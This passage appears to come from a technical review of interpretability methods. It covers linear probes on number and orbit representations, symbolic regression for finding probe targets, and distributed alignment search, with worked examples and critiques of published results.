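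Their results also complicate the comparison of bases. In Llama 3 8B, κ for the remainder after division by 3 is 99.8%. That remainder is the last digit in base 3, the base in which Levy and Geva's all-digit score for the same network was 0.06. The two studies used different layers and probes, but the most likely explanation is that the all-digit score combined one readable digit with several unreadable ones. For division by 9, which involves the last two digits in base 3, κ is only 10.5%. In DeepSeek-V3, a much larger network, κ is 92% for division by 9 and 84% for division by 7. "Language models encode numbers in base 10" is therefore a good summary of which complete set of digits is easiest to read, but a linear probe can also read other facts about a number, such as its remainder after division by 3.

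The preference for tens seems to come from the numbers people write. Fu and colleagues trained small transformers on addition in other bases. After training in base 15, the remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15 were readable, while after training in base 16 none were. This gives some empirical support to Kantamneni and Tegmark's argument that the way people count is a reason to include multiples of ten among the candidates, although it doesn't confirm period 100 in particular.

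### Kepler or Newton

The second comparison concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described a planet's path as an ellipse, while Isaac Newton explained it by a force that pulls the planet towards the sun at every moment. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines which description a transformer learns when it is trained to predict a planet's next position. An earlier study had looked for a force law in such a network and did not find Newton's.

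They trained networks on simulated orbits of 100 positions each and varied the context, the number of past positions a network can use. They fitted linear probes for two sets of targets. The Newtonian targets were the strength of the force and its two components. The Keplerian targets were half the length and half the width of the ellipse, and the two components of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the ellipse's long axis and grows as the ellipse becomes more elongated.

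| Context | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Neither high score would be persuasive alone. The planet's current position, which the network receives as input, determines the force, so a wide untrained network might make much of the force readable. The raw coordinates would not be enough, since for circular orbits in the same range of sizes, a linear function of them predicts a component of the force with an R² of only 0.28. But even the networks supposed to favour the other description score about 0.9, which many probing papers would report as a success.

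The crossover is harder to explain away. If force were simply an easy target, both networks would score equally high on it. If one network's activations were simply easier to read, that network would win on both targets. Here each network wins on one. The share of variance that the probe leaves unexplained changes by a factor of about 100 for force and about 50 for the ellipse, in opposite directions. At intermediate context lengths the scores shift steadily from one pattern to the other. (One figure caption has the two descriptions the wrong way round, but the text is clear.)

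The long-context network's lower score for force is the more informative half of the crossover. Lack of information can't explain it, because that network receives the same two latest positions as the short-context network and up to 98 more. The short-context network may score lower on the ellipse because it receives only two positions. Two exact positions determine the whole orbit when the law of gravity and the time step are fixed, but a small error in either position causes a large error in the speed and hence in the ellipse.

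There is also a reason to expect force to be readable with a context of two, whatever the network does internally. For a planet of unit mass and a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × force.

Force is thus approximately a linear function of the network's two input positions and its correct output. If an activation retains both positions and already contains an accurate prediction, a linear probe can recover the force from them, even if the network made its prediction without first calculating the force. To show that the network calculates the force first, a researcher would need to change the force in its activations and see whether the predicted position changes accordingly.

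Each R² in the comparison is the highest over all the places that Liu and colleagues probed, including the inputs and outputs of every attention and feedforward block. Taking the best layer raises all four scores, but it raises the low ones more because the high ones are already close to 1, so the crossover probably looks smaller here than it is at a typical layer. The best layer for the strength of the force may not be the best for its direction, so the four maxima can't show that any single layer holds a complete Newtonian or Keplerian description. Readers can check this in the appendix, where Liu and colleagues report the scores for each layer.

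Calling a target Newtonian or geometric is also partly a matter of interpretation. In these simulations the force has strength 1/r², where r is the distance from the sun, so a probe for the force could also be described as reading a geometric quantity. Conversely, the reciprocal of the ellipse's half-length, which Liu and colleagues also probed, is −2 times the planet's energy per unit mass, a quantity from Newtonian mechanics. Described more cautiously, the quantity easiest to read from the short-context network changes at every step, while those easiest to read from the long-context network are constant over the whole orbit. Those constants have only one value per orbit, so probes for them need training and test sets that share no orbits.

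### What each study disclosed, controlled and left open

| Study | Disclosed | Controlled | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The reason for using logarithms; accuracy within 1% as well as R² | Nonlinear probes; a random direction in the intervention | How much the probes add to the length of the number |
| Levy and Geva | All 15 bases, both averaged over layers and at the best layer; how they set the factor of 19 | Two ways of splitting numbers into tokens; number words | Base 5 against base 10 in Mistral's best layers; scores digit by digit; an untrained network |
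| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Why they chose each period; the effect of using 361 numbers; tasks on which the helix does worse | Held-out numbers; shuffled numbers; principal components and a polynomial | Periods other than the four; period 100 on numbers above 99 |
| Fu and colleagues | Remainders for every divisor from 2 to 10, including those at chance | The same text for each architecture; altered text; raw number frequencies | Whether the networks use the remainders that a probe can read |
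| Liu and colleagues | Scores at every layer; a longer list of targets than the seven in the main comparison | Both sets of targets in both networks; intermediate context lengths | An untrained network; whether changing the encoded force changes the prediction |

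## Letting symbolic regression propose the target

Levy and Geva compared fifteen number bases, and Liu and colleagues compared forces with ellipses, but in both cases people chose the candidates. Symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits data, can produce targets that nobody has thought of. Because it tries far more formulas than a person would list, it needs the usual precautions for large candidate families even more than other searches do.

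### Expression trees and the trade-off curve

A symbolic regression program stores each formula as a tree. The leaves are variables and constants, and operators such as + or × join the branches. The tree for v·v + x·x has four leaves and three operators, seven nodes in all. The program starts with a large population of random trees, discards those that fit the data worst, and makes new ones from the best. A mutation changes one node, for instance from × to +, and a crossover swaps branches between two trees. PySR, a program that several of the studies below use, also simplifies formulas and tunes their constants, as Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) explain in *SymTorch*.

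Longer formulas can fit better simply because they are longer, so the program reports a Pareto front, the best-fitting formula it found at each length. Suppose a network holds the number v² + x² + ½x⁴, which is twice the energy of a particle in a potential well, and that position x and velocity v are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Four formulas then have the following R² values, calculated after the best rescaling and shift.

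| Nodes | Formula | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | x·x | 0.67 |
| 7 | v·v + x·x | 0.965 |
| 8 | v·v + exp(x·x) | 0.997 |
| 15 | v·v + x·x·(1 + 0.5·x·x) | 1 |

A common rule is to pick the point where the curve flattens out. Here that could easily be the exponential, which is wrong but hard to distinguish from the true formula, because exp(x²) = 1 + x² + ½x⁴ + …. Data from a wider range would separate them. At x = 2, the first three terms add up to 13, while exp(x²) is about 55.

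Looking inside a network can make the search easier. If a law has the form a(b(x)), with N candidates for each part, fitting it all at once means considering N² combinations. Tan and colleagues point out that if separate parts of the network compute a and b, a researcher can fit a and b separately and consider only 2N candidates. *Weights to Code* (2026) extends this approach by running PySR on every small module of a transformer designed so that each module turns a few numbers into one.

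### From an activation to a frozen formula

For a search over probe targets, the procedure could be:

1. Split the data by independent unit, as for any other search.
2. Choose a single number to read from the activations, such as one neuron or one principal component, without using any candidate target.
3. Train a flexible neural network to predict this number from the known state variables. If it can't, a formula in those variables almost certainly can't either.
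4. Run the symbolic search on the training data, and choose one formula from the curve on the selection set, by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Freeze the formula, including its constants.
6. On fresh data, train a linear probe for the formula's value. Compare it with the formula's own floor and with rival formulas of similar length.

Step 3 comes from Schönfeld, Beucler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation*. They wanted equations for the variables a neural network used to summarise past weather, and found that training the network was much faster than the symbolic search.

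Step 6 is easier to pass than it looks. The number from step 2 is a linear function of the activation, so if the formula has a correlation of 0.95 with it on fresh data, some linear probe for the formula must have an R² of at least 0.90. The evidence for the formula is instead that it is short, holds for new states, and does better than the alternatives.

A coordinate may also mix several variables. Tan and colleagues trained a network on disguised data from the Lorenz system, three short equations that produce chaotic motion. The network recovered the shape of the motion, but only up to an arbitrary linear transformation, and the formulas they extracted were not the Lorenz equations.

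### Formulas that return the label

A supervised probe's output is a poor choice for step 2. A probe trained to predict energy outputs an approximation of energy, so a search on that output will tend to return the formula for energy regardless of what the network computes.

In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) ran a sparse regression, which builds a formula from a fixed library of terms, with the known energies of three simple mechanical systems as its target. For a pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity ω, it returned 0.50ω² − 9.81 cos θ, which is exactly right. They call this a check of the pipeline and not a discovery, because they had supplied both the energies and the terms.

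They also show that working without labels is hard. They trained a network to output any quantity that stays nearly constant along a trajectory but differs between trajectories. The output's squared correlation with energy was 0.71 for a projectile and below 0.001 for a pendulum and a mass on a spring. Adding a small reward for matching the true energy at the start of each trajectory raised all three above 0.99. One likely reason for the failure is that the time steps were only 0.005 seconds apart, so almost any smooth function of the state changes little from one step to the next.

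*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) applies symbolic regression to the output of a supervised linear probe, which predicts the total internal energy of a simulated gas from the activations of a network trained to forecast the gas. For one simulation, PySR returned 1.48 × pressure, close to the true value of 1.5 × pressure. This mostly shows that the probe learned its labels. The network also receives the pressure as input, so a sum over the raw input should predict the energy almost perfectly. The paper's raw-input baseline has a correlation of only 0.32, so it is probably a poor fit.

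Formulas that differ from the label are more interesting. In a simulated red supergiant star, the formula was 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where P is pressure, ρ is density and v is radial velocity. Internò and colleagues interpret the second term as a correction for moving gas and cite its units as evidence. But they had set PySR to penalise formulas with inconsistent units, so consistent units were almost guaranteed. In a third simulation, a supernova, the probe failed, with a correlation of about 0.2. PySR still returned a formula, in which the energy doesn't grow in proportion to the pressure. Step 3 comes first because the search always returns a formula, even when the probe fails.

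### Correlation with an unlabelled variable

Miles, Carbone and colleagues (2021) avoided the circularity in *Machine learning of Kondo physics using variational autoencoders and symbolic regression*. They trained an autoencoder on about 28,000 simulated spectra of an impurity in a metal. An autoencoder compresses its input into a few latent variables and then reconstructs the input from them. Three parameters determine each spectrum: the impurity's energy level ε, the repulsion U between two electrons on it, and the strength Γ of its coupling to the metal. The autoencoder never received these parameters. After training, it used only two of its ten latent variables. For each of the two, the researchers searched for the formula in U/Γ, ε/U and ε/Γ that correlated best with it, subtracting 0.01 from the score for every node in the formula.

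For the first variable, the search consistently found ε(ε + U)/(UΓ). This is the main term in the logarithm of the Kondo temperature, which sets the energy scale of the impurity's behaviour at low temperatures:

log T_K = (π/2) · ε(ε + U)/(UΓ) + ½ log(UΓ/2).

The search recovered only part of the formula, although Miles and colleagues describe this as rediscovering it. The expression they found has a correlation of 0.77 with the latent variable (59% of the variance), and the complete formula has 0.96 (92%). The search could not have found the second term, because it couldn't use logarithms and because no combination of the three ratios gives UΓ. When they allowed logarithms and the raw parameters, the missing factors tended to appear, along with several superfluous terms.

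The second variable seemed to measure an asymmetry that physicists would write as (U + 2ε)/Γ. The search returned ε/(U + Γ), which correlated with the variable better than the expected formula did. When the researchers restricted the search to the middle of the variable's range, where most of the data lay, it returned the expected formula. They explain, sensibly, that the autoencoder ordered very asymmetric spectra poorly. But they made the restriction only after seeing an unexpected answer, so the second result needs a test on new data.

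### Matching the direction of change

Rescaling or shifting a variable doesn't change the strength of its correlation with another variable, but a nonlinear transformation can. A network that tracks energy may represent the cube of the energy, or some other increasing function of it with no simple formula. A search for a direct match then has to find both the quantity and the function applied to it.

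Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, remove the distortion from the problem. Suppose that a neuron computes f(x) = φ(g(x)), where g is the quantity we want and φ is an unknown function that always rises. By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) · ∇g(x).

The gradient ∇f lists how fast f changes with each input variable. Because φ′ is a positive number, ∇f and ∇g point in the same direction and differ only in length. Dividing each by its length makes them equal. The search therefore looks for a formula T that minimises the average of

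‖ ∇T/‖∇T‖ − ∇f/‖∇f‖ ‖².

For g = x² + v² at x = 3 and v = 4, the gradient is (6, 8), which normalises to (0.6, 0.8). For g³ it is (11250, 15000), which also normalises to (0.6, 0.8). The candidate x² + 2v² gives a different direction, (0.35, 0.94), so the search can reject it. If φ is strictly decreasing instead, the normalised gradients reverse and the search finds −g.

In twelve experiments, Patel and Wetzel trained networks to output one number for each input. The number had to be similar for two inputs that shared some property, such as two moments on the same trajectory, and different for an input that didn't. The networks never received the property's value. The retrieved formulas matched the correct ones in all twelve cases, up to scale, sign and small errors in the constants.

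| Quantity | Correct formula | Retrieved formula |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant of a 2×2 matrix | A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁ | A₁₂A₂₁ − A₁₁A₂₂ |
| Energy, first potential | ½v² + ½x² + ¼x⁴ | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
| Energy, second potential | ½v² + ½x² + exp(x + 1) | v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684) |
| Angular momentum | x₁v₂ − x₂v₁ | x₂v₁ − x₁v₂ |
| Spacetime interval | t² − x₁² − x₂² − x₃² | x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − t² |

However, Patel and Wetzel picked the formula on each trade-off curve that most resembled the known answer. They report that this was often the formula at the steepest drop in error, but relying on that rule could select the wrong formula when the answer is unknown. For the first potential, the curve also contained the exponential approximation from the earlier table. And when a network had learned only a polynomial approximation of the right quantity, they widened the range of the training data, which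 again requires knowing what to expect.

The method also needs gradients with respect to the variables in the formula, so those variables must be continuous and feed into the network, which rules out words and Othello moves. With a single variable, the normalised gradient is just +1 or −1, so all increasing functions score the same.

Gradient matching finds g but not φ, and a linear probe is sensitive to φ, as in the earlier z³ example. After finding g, a researcher can therefore plot the neuron's value against g on the selection data, choose a simple curve, and freeze the transformed g as the probe's target.

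### How well a useless formula can fit

Consider formulas with five leaves, four variables to put in them, and four operators that each join two branches. Such trees have 14 possible shapes. Each has four operators and five leaves to fill in, so the number of trees is

14 × 4⁴ × 4⁵ = 3,670,016.

If the number read from the network has nothing to do with any of the variables, its correlation with a given formula on n independent points has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.045 for 500 points. The highest correlation among M formulas is then at most about

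√(2 ln M / n) = √(2 × 15.1 / 500) ≈ 0.25.

That is an R² of only 0.06. Many of the trees are duplicates, since a + b equals b + a, but the bound would still be 0.23 if only one tree in ten were distinct. With ten leaves there are more than 10¹⁵ trees, and the bound rises only to 0.37.

Description length leads to almost the same threshold. Specifying one of 3,670,016 formulas takes log₂ M, or 21.8 bits. With normally distributed errors, a formula with correlation r shortens the description of the n values by

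−(n/2) · log₂(1 − r²) bits.

For 500 points, this exceeds 21.8 bits once r is above 0.24. The two thresholds agree because −ln(1 − r²) is close to r² when r is small, so both reduce to nr²/2 > ln M. Each fitted constant requires about ½ log₂ n more bits by a standard approximation, or 4.5 bits here.

A correlation of 0.9 on 500 independent points is therefore not luck, even with millions of candidates. But if the 500 points come from only 20 orbits and the number is constant along each orbit, a formula needs a correlation of about 0.88 to justify its length. Neither threshold helps choose between the right formula and a near miss such as the exponential, since both fit far better than a useless formula could.

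### Force laws that change with the sample

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used symbolic regression to look for a law of gravity in a transformer's outputs. They trained the transformer, which had 109 million parameters, on ten million sequences of simulated planetary positions, and its predictions of the next position had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) to output the strength of the force between planet and sun, and ran PySR on those outputs with the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r as variables. On five samples of 1,000 points, PySR returned five different formulas, none of which matched Newton's law that F is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

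| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

As a control, they repeated the procedure with a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. It estimated each force from the two most similar training examples. PySR recovered Newton's law from its outputs in all five samples, so the data and settings were adequate. The control doesn't show that PySR could find a correct law from outputs with errors as large as the transformer's.

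Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but their appendix supports a weaker conclusion. It describes one fine-tuned network and five random samples from one test set, so all five formulas describe the same function over the same range. If m₁ is the planet's mass, which is at most a thousandth of the sun's, the second formula is constant to five decimal places. The third and fourth oscillate so fast as m₁ changes that their values are practically random. PySR probably found nothing that described the outputs well and returned whatever happened to fit each sample best.

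Disagreement between the formulas found in different samples is a useful warning because a researcher can detect it without knowing the right answer. A real law has the same form in every sample, whereas a formula that fits accidental patterns changes from sample to sample. The test takes only a few more runs. It works best if the samples differ systematically, for instance in the mass of the star, and if the researcher compares the formulas' values rather than how they are written, since two formulas can look different and agree everywhere. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a shortcut that works in every sample will produce the same wrong formula each time.

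The result is also weak evidence about what the activations encode. Vafa and colleagues deliberately studied outputs, partly because probe results depend on how the investigator defines the state, as the Othello case shows. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original activations may have lacked information about the force, or fine-tuning may have destroyed it. Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment and found signs that fine-tuning had destroyed it. A linear probe on the unchanged network predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91 on 50 sets of new conditions, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. PySR found a 1/r² term plus a remainder in the probe's output, though this is expected from a probe trained on the force. Liu and colleagues found another weakness in Vafa's network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and a linear probe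 could recover the coordinates from its embeddings of these symbols with an R² of only 0.86.

### Candidates from known algorithms

Researchers can also take candidates from existing theory instead of searching freely. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and compared their internal features with the terms of a formula that physicists have used since 1935. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, took their candidates from textbook methods for solving equations.

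Their transformers received the position and velocity of a mass on a spring at regular intervals Δt and predicted the next pair of values. A 2×2 matrix A describes how position and velocity change over time. A linear multistep method uses AΔt, a Taylor expansion uses its powers, such as (AΔt)³, and the exact method uses the matrix exponential e^(AΔt), which turns each state directly into the next. A network that uses one of these methods should therefore represent the corresponding quantity. The researchers trained 25 networks of different sizes and compared the three quantities.

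| Test | AΔt | (AΔt)³ | e^(AΔt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of a linear probe, best network | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between probe score and the network's accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Share of activation variance explained, best network | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that still beat guessing when the quantity's prediction replaces the activation | 44% | 44% | 72% |

Any of the three might have looked convincing alone. To find out whether the first two were by-products, Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from only e^(AΔt) and repeated the first and third tests. AΔt and (AΔt)³ scored about as well as they had in the real networks, which supports the conclusion that the networks mainly use the matrix exponential. Todorov used the same kind of simulation for the motor cortex.

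With friction added to the spring, no quantity on the same list explained more than 16% of the variance in the activations, and all three together explained less than a quarter. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the networks may use a method that isn't on the list. The low explained variance at least shows that the list is incomplete, and it would be reasonable to start a free search at that point.

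They also tried something between a list and a free search. In a simpler task, networks had to infer a number w from examples of y = wx. The probe's target could be any polynomial a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₙwⁿ, with coefficients chosen to suit the probe. Some networks encoded w, a few encoded w², and others encoded neither. Powers above the second added almost nothing. When they edited the activations of the networks that encoded w² to represent w = 0.5, the outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if those activations don't store the sign.

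## Comparing targets with learned rotations

A probe can predict a quantity that the network never uses. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this by editing a quantity in the activations and observing the output, but such an edit requires knowing where the network stores the quantity. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this location. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher has to specify the algorithm's intermediate variables, so they can also use DAS to compare different definitions of a variable.

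DAS relies on interchange interventions. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, replaces part of the base's activation with the corresponding part of the source's, and completes the forward pass. Swapping individual neurons assumes that a particular set of neurons encodes the variable, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out. DAS rotates the activations first, so it can swap a variable that is spread over many neurons.

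### One run, step by step

1. State an algorithm that solves the network's task and has a named intermediate variable v. It must specify how the output depends on v and on the rest of the input.
2. Draw pairs of inputs. For each pair, work out the output y* that the algorithm gives for the base input when v has its value from the source.
3. Choose a layer, a position in the input and the number k of coordinates to swap.
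4. Run the network on both inputs and multiply the activations x_b and x_s by a rotation matrix R.
5. Copy the first k coordinates of R·x_s over the first k coordinates of R·x_b.
6. Undo the rotation and let the network continue from the altered activation.
7. Adjust R by gradient descent so that y* becomes more likely, without changing the network's own weights. Repeat from step 4.

The loss that step 7 reduces is

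L(R) = −Σ log p_R(y* | b, s),

where the sum runs over the pairs and p_R is the probability that the network assigns after the swap. The result is a score called interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (pairs for which the network's output after the swap is y*) / (all pairs).

Steps 4 to 6 amount to a single formula,

new activation = x_b + P(x_s − x_b),

where P projects onto the k-dimensional subspace that R selects. Only the subspace matters, and turning the axes inside it changes nothing. A k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space has k(d − k) adjustable numbers. One direction in 512 dimensions has 511, about as many as a linear probe has weights, but a subspace of 256 dimensions in 768 has 131,072.

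### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a network multiplies two numbers a and b, and its activation at some layer is (a + b, a − b). The later layers compute ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, which equals ab. The algorithm under test stores a and then multiplies it by b, so v = a.

For example, a base input with a = 3 and b = 1 has activations (4, 2), and a source input with a = 5 and b = 2 has activations (7, 3). The algorithm predicts that replacing the base's a with the source's will give an output of 5 × 1 = 5. Copying the first coordinate without rotating gives (7, 2) and an output of 11.25, because neither coordinate holds a alone.

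A clockwise rotation by 45° turns (x₁, x₂) into ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₂ − x₁)/√2), which here is (√2·a, −√2·b). The base becomes (3√2, −√2) and the source (5√2, −2√2). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (5√2, −√2), and rotating back gives (6, 4). This is the activation for a = 5 and b = 1, from which the network outputs (36 − 16)/4 = 5. The same rotation works for every pair, so IIA is 100%.

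However, another algorithm also scores 100%. It computes s = a + b and d = a − b, then (s² − d²)/4. For v = s, it predicts an output of 11.25 after the swap, which is what the network outputs without any rotation. IIA therefore can't distinguish a from a + b here, so intervening doesn't remove the feature fallacy.

A third algorithm computes s = a + b and then b(s − b). It also multiplies correctly, but for the same swap it predicts 1 × (7 − 1) = 6, and no rotation makes the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions on every pair. The two algorithms that use s define it the same way and differ only in how they use it. A low IIA can therefore come from an error elsewhere in the algorithm, even when the variable is right.

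### One run per candidate

Training changes only the rotation, and the researcher supplies the variable, so DAS can't propose a better definition the way symbolic regression can. To compare candidate targets, a researcher has to run DAS separately for each one, with the same layers, subspace sizes, random seeds and number of training steps. Subspace size matters because a larger subspace gives the search more freedom. At the extreme, swapping the whole activation in the multiplication example always produces the source's output, which would confirm any algorithm in which v alone determines the output.

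The input pairs also have to include cases where the candidates predict different results. Suppose a researcher uses DAS to test whether Othello-GPT records a disc as black or white, or as mine or yours. Black is to move in the base and white in the source, and the source has a black disc on a square that is also occupied in the base. If the network records colour, the swap should put a black disc on that square. If it records mine/yours, the swap should put a white disc there, because the source disc is "yours" and "yours" means white when black is to move. When the same player is to move in both inputs, the two candidates predict the same board. About half of randomly drawn pairs would be of this kind, and they would raise the wrong candidate's score without helping to identify the right one.

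### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a task with four objects w, x, y and z. The answer is "true" if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. They trained a three-layer network to solve the task perfectly and compared three algorithms. One computes both equalities, one computes only w = x before the final step, and one stores only the identity of w. The table gives IIA for layers of 16 neurons and eight coordinates per variable. Guessing would score about 0.50.

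| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Best groups of neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Left equality | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of w | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The last column comes from a brute-force search over groups of neighbouring neurons, without rotation. It would have missed the equalities almost entirely.

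The scores are somewhat too high because they are for training data and are the best of three random seeds, but the gap of 0.48 between the first and third rows is far too large for this to explain. The first two rows differ because gradient descent missed a better rotation in the separate run for the left equality, which scored only 0.90. With eight coordinates each, the two equalities fill all 16 dimensions, so a rotation that swaps both perfectly also swaps the left one perfectly. A slightly low IIA can therefore come from a failed search, which is a reason to give every candidate several seeds.

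A perfect score also needs checking, because swapping a subspace that holds both w and x transfers whether they are equal, even if the network hasn't yet compared them. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by training a second rotation inside the subspace for left equality, to look for a smaller part that held the identity of w. It scored about 0.51, so the subspace apparently encoded whether the objects were equal and no longer held their identities.

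The same check changed the conclusion of their second experiment. They used BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, as "a man in a taxi" implies "a man in a car". The algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second, and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. Its IIA was 1.00 in the ninth layer. But a second rotation split the entailment subspace into representations of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore encoded the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation, rather than the relation itself. An algorithm that stored only the identity of the first word had scored up to 0.96 in the same layer, so the candidates' scores were close in the main comparison.

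### Boundless DAS

Ordinary DAS needs a separate run for each subspace size. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and mixes source and base in that proportion. The weights are close to 1 on one side of a movable boundary and close to 0 on the other. Training moves the boundary and gradually sharpens it. For the final evaluation, the weights become exactly 0 or 1.

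They used it on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The prompt asked the model to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and the model answered correctly 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that would all solve the task. The floor in the table is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with a random rotation.

| Intermediate variable | Floor | Best IIA |
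|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The midpoint between the prices | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The two prices as one unit | 0.60 | 0.72 |

As with probes, each target needs its own floor. The first and third candidates differ by 0.20 in raw score, but the first is 0.40 above its floor and the third only 0.10. Each score is the best over seven layers, many positions and three seeds.

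The low score for the pair of prices is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues swapped activations only from the first digit of the amount onwards (apart from one control position), and the prices come earlier in the prompt. The network may well store the prices at those earlier positions and retrieve them when it processes the amount. If so, the low score would show only that the prices aren't stored at the positions tested.

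In successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions, which gives roughly 0.8 to 1.5 million free parameters, compared with about 4,000 for a linear probe. Each run also learns how many dimensions to use, so one candidate may get more than another. A strict comparison would report these numbers of dimensions or rerun every candidate with the same number.

### Arbitrary output words

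With that much freedom, the search may construct a variable instead of finding one. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) measured this with 29 linguistic tasks and the Pythia language models. In one task, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method had to supply a single direction, so k = 1. Its score was how much the swap raised the log odds of the source's word against the base's word, so 0 means no effect. DAS learned its direction from 400 examples and was scored on 100 others.

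CausalGym adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks by replacing the correct output words with "dog" and "give". DAS then has to find a direction that makes the network output "dog" after a singular subject and "give" after a plural one, which is an arbitrary pairing. Selectivity is again the score on the real task minus the score on the control task.

| Pythia model | DAS, real task | Probe, real task | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
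|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

On the real tasks, DAS had roughly three times the effect of a linear probe's direction. In the largest model, its effect was 9.95, but its selectivity was only 2.48. Arora and colleagues took the best position in each layer and averaged over layers, so at the positions where DAS did best on the real tasks, its effect on the arbitrary words must have been at least 9.95 − 2.48 = 7.47. DAS could therefore produce about three quarters of its effect in this model for an association that the network had never learned.

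The control task is a weaker test of a probe than of DAS. A probe is trained on the activations and class of each sentence, and changing the output words changes neither. Its direction is therefore the same on both tasks, and nothing in its training would make it favour "dog" over "give". Its selectivity is high because it can't overfit to the output, which doesn't show that it found a better variable. Selectivity is fairer for comparing several targets when DAS finds all the directions.

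Untrained networks raise the same concern. Geiger and colleagues could not raise IIA above chance in small random networks, but they could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16 input numbers. Arora and colleagues report that DAS also had an effect in Pythia before any training. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a randomly initialised network with the same architecture as Alpaca and reached an IIA of up to 69%. Always giving the most common answer would score 66%, so this result was close to that baseline.

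### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the rotation becomes an arbitrary invertible function, which they call an alignment map. They proved that for any network and any algorithm, some alignment map then gives a perfect IIA, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
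- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has activations that produce it.
- The network has room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

In the simplest case, with one variable v in one layer, the map puts v in the first coordinate and a code identifying the input in the others. After a swap, the coordinates hold the source's v and the base's code. These determine what the algorithm would output, so the inverse map can send each combination to an activation from which the network produces that output. If v is the same in both inputs, the swap changes nothing, and the output is right because the network solves the task. The map is in effect a lookup table, and it requires only that the network keep inputs distinct and be able to produce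 every output.

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained an invertible neural network as the map. When they applied it to a network trained on the equality task, IIA no longer declined from the first layer to the third, and both algorithms based on equalities scored close to 100% at every layer. The most complex map still reached more than 80% on an untrained network.

Their language task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's variable is whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained Pythia models of four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can. In one case, the loss stayed flat for about 2,000 steps before it dropped, so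 a shorter training run would have looked like evidence against the algorithm.

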